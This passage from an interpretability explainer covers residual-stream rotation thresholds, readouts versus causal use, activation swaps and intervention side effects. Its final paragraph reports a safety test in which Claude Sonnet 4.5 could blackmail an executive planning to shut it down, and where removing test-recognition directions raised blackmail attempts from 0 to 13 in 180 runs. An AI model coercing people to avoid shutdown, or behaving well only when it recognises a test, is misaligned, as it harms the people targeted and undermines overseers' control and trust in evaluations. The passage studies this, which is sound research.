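Researchers tested this prediction in 2026 by slightly rotating the residual stream in an early layer of Gemma-2-9B and measuring the change near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect, but beyond a certain angle the effect grew quickly. They measured this angle for two directions and for mixtures of them, then fitted an exponent to the results. An exponent of 2 means that only the overall size of the rotation matters, after accounting for the network's sensitivity to each direction. A higher exponent means that mixtures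 need a larger rotation than pure directions do.

| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average differences between matched sentences, for example in gender | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions selected for a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Average differences between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
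| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for matched sentences also held in five other models, but the effect is small. With an exponent of 2.42, an even mixture needs a push only about 6% larger than a pure direction does, while fully independent thresholds would require one 41% larger. A high exponent also isn't enough to identify a feature, because a search for directions with the highest exponents found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. The experiments support the prediction, but they don't show how much interference a model removes in normal operation.

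Anthropic's researchers saw a stronger effect with mixtures of whole words. They replaced a country's embedding with a weighted average of two countries' embeddings and followed the activations through the layers. In early layers, the activations changed in proportion to the weights. From about 38% of the way through the network, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly at a certain weight. This resembles the collapse of mixed inputs that Backour measured. Such a switch would remove a small unwanted contribution from another word, but it would also destroy an intentional mixture.

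### Readable information that the model doesn't use

A successful readout shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in a vector to an explanation of the network's computation. A probe supports a claim near the bottom of this scale, while claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behavior.

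*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test with eight passages in different languages. For a Spanish passage, the word *Spanish* was about equally readable whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or detect a sentence in another language. The researchers then swapped *Spanish* for *French* in the residual stream. The model named the language as French, and its author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. Only the first two tasks therefore depended on the part of the vector that the readout measures, although the readout was correct in all four.

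A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readout, so a missing readout doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no character counts appeared in the readout, and swapping numbers had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The model must have had some representation of the length in both cases.

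The swap uses inner products. For *spider* and *ant*, it computes how much of each probe vector the residual stream contains, correcting for the overlap between the two vectors, and then exchanges the amounts. It leaves the part of the residual stream orthogonal to both vectors unchanged. In the question about the animal that spins webs, the swap changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, it produced the intended answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

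Interference also affects interventions. Adding 10 units along one direction changes the readout of a feature whose direction has cosine 0.1 with it by 1, as much as if that feature had appeared at full strength. A change in behavior may therefore come from a feature that the researcher didn't mean to change. RAVEL measures such side effects, and control interventions can help rule them out. Nalagatla reports that flipping the signs of a category's coordinates suppressed the concept in four language models, while a change of the same size without the flip, or a flip of other coordinates, had no effect.

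Explained variance is a poor guide to what a model uses. Anthropic's researchers took the average activation for a concept, subtracted the average for other concepts, and split the result into a sum of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, and replaced either the lens part or the remainder with that of another item, at equal strength. Swapping the lens part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder could still matter for tasks other than naming the concept.

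An intervention can also reveal behavior that a readout alone leaves uncertain. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails it could use to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. Words such as *fake* and *fictional* appeared in the readout, which suggested that the model recognized the test. When the researchers removed the directions of 28 such tokens, the share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Recognizing the test therefore seems to have contributed to the model's good behavior, though removing 28 directions also removes part of every feature that overlaps with them.
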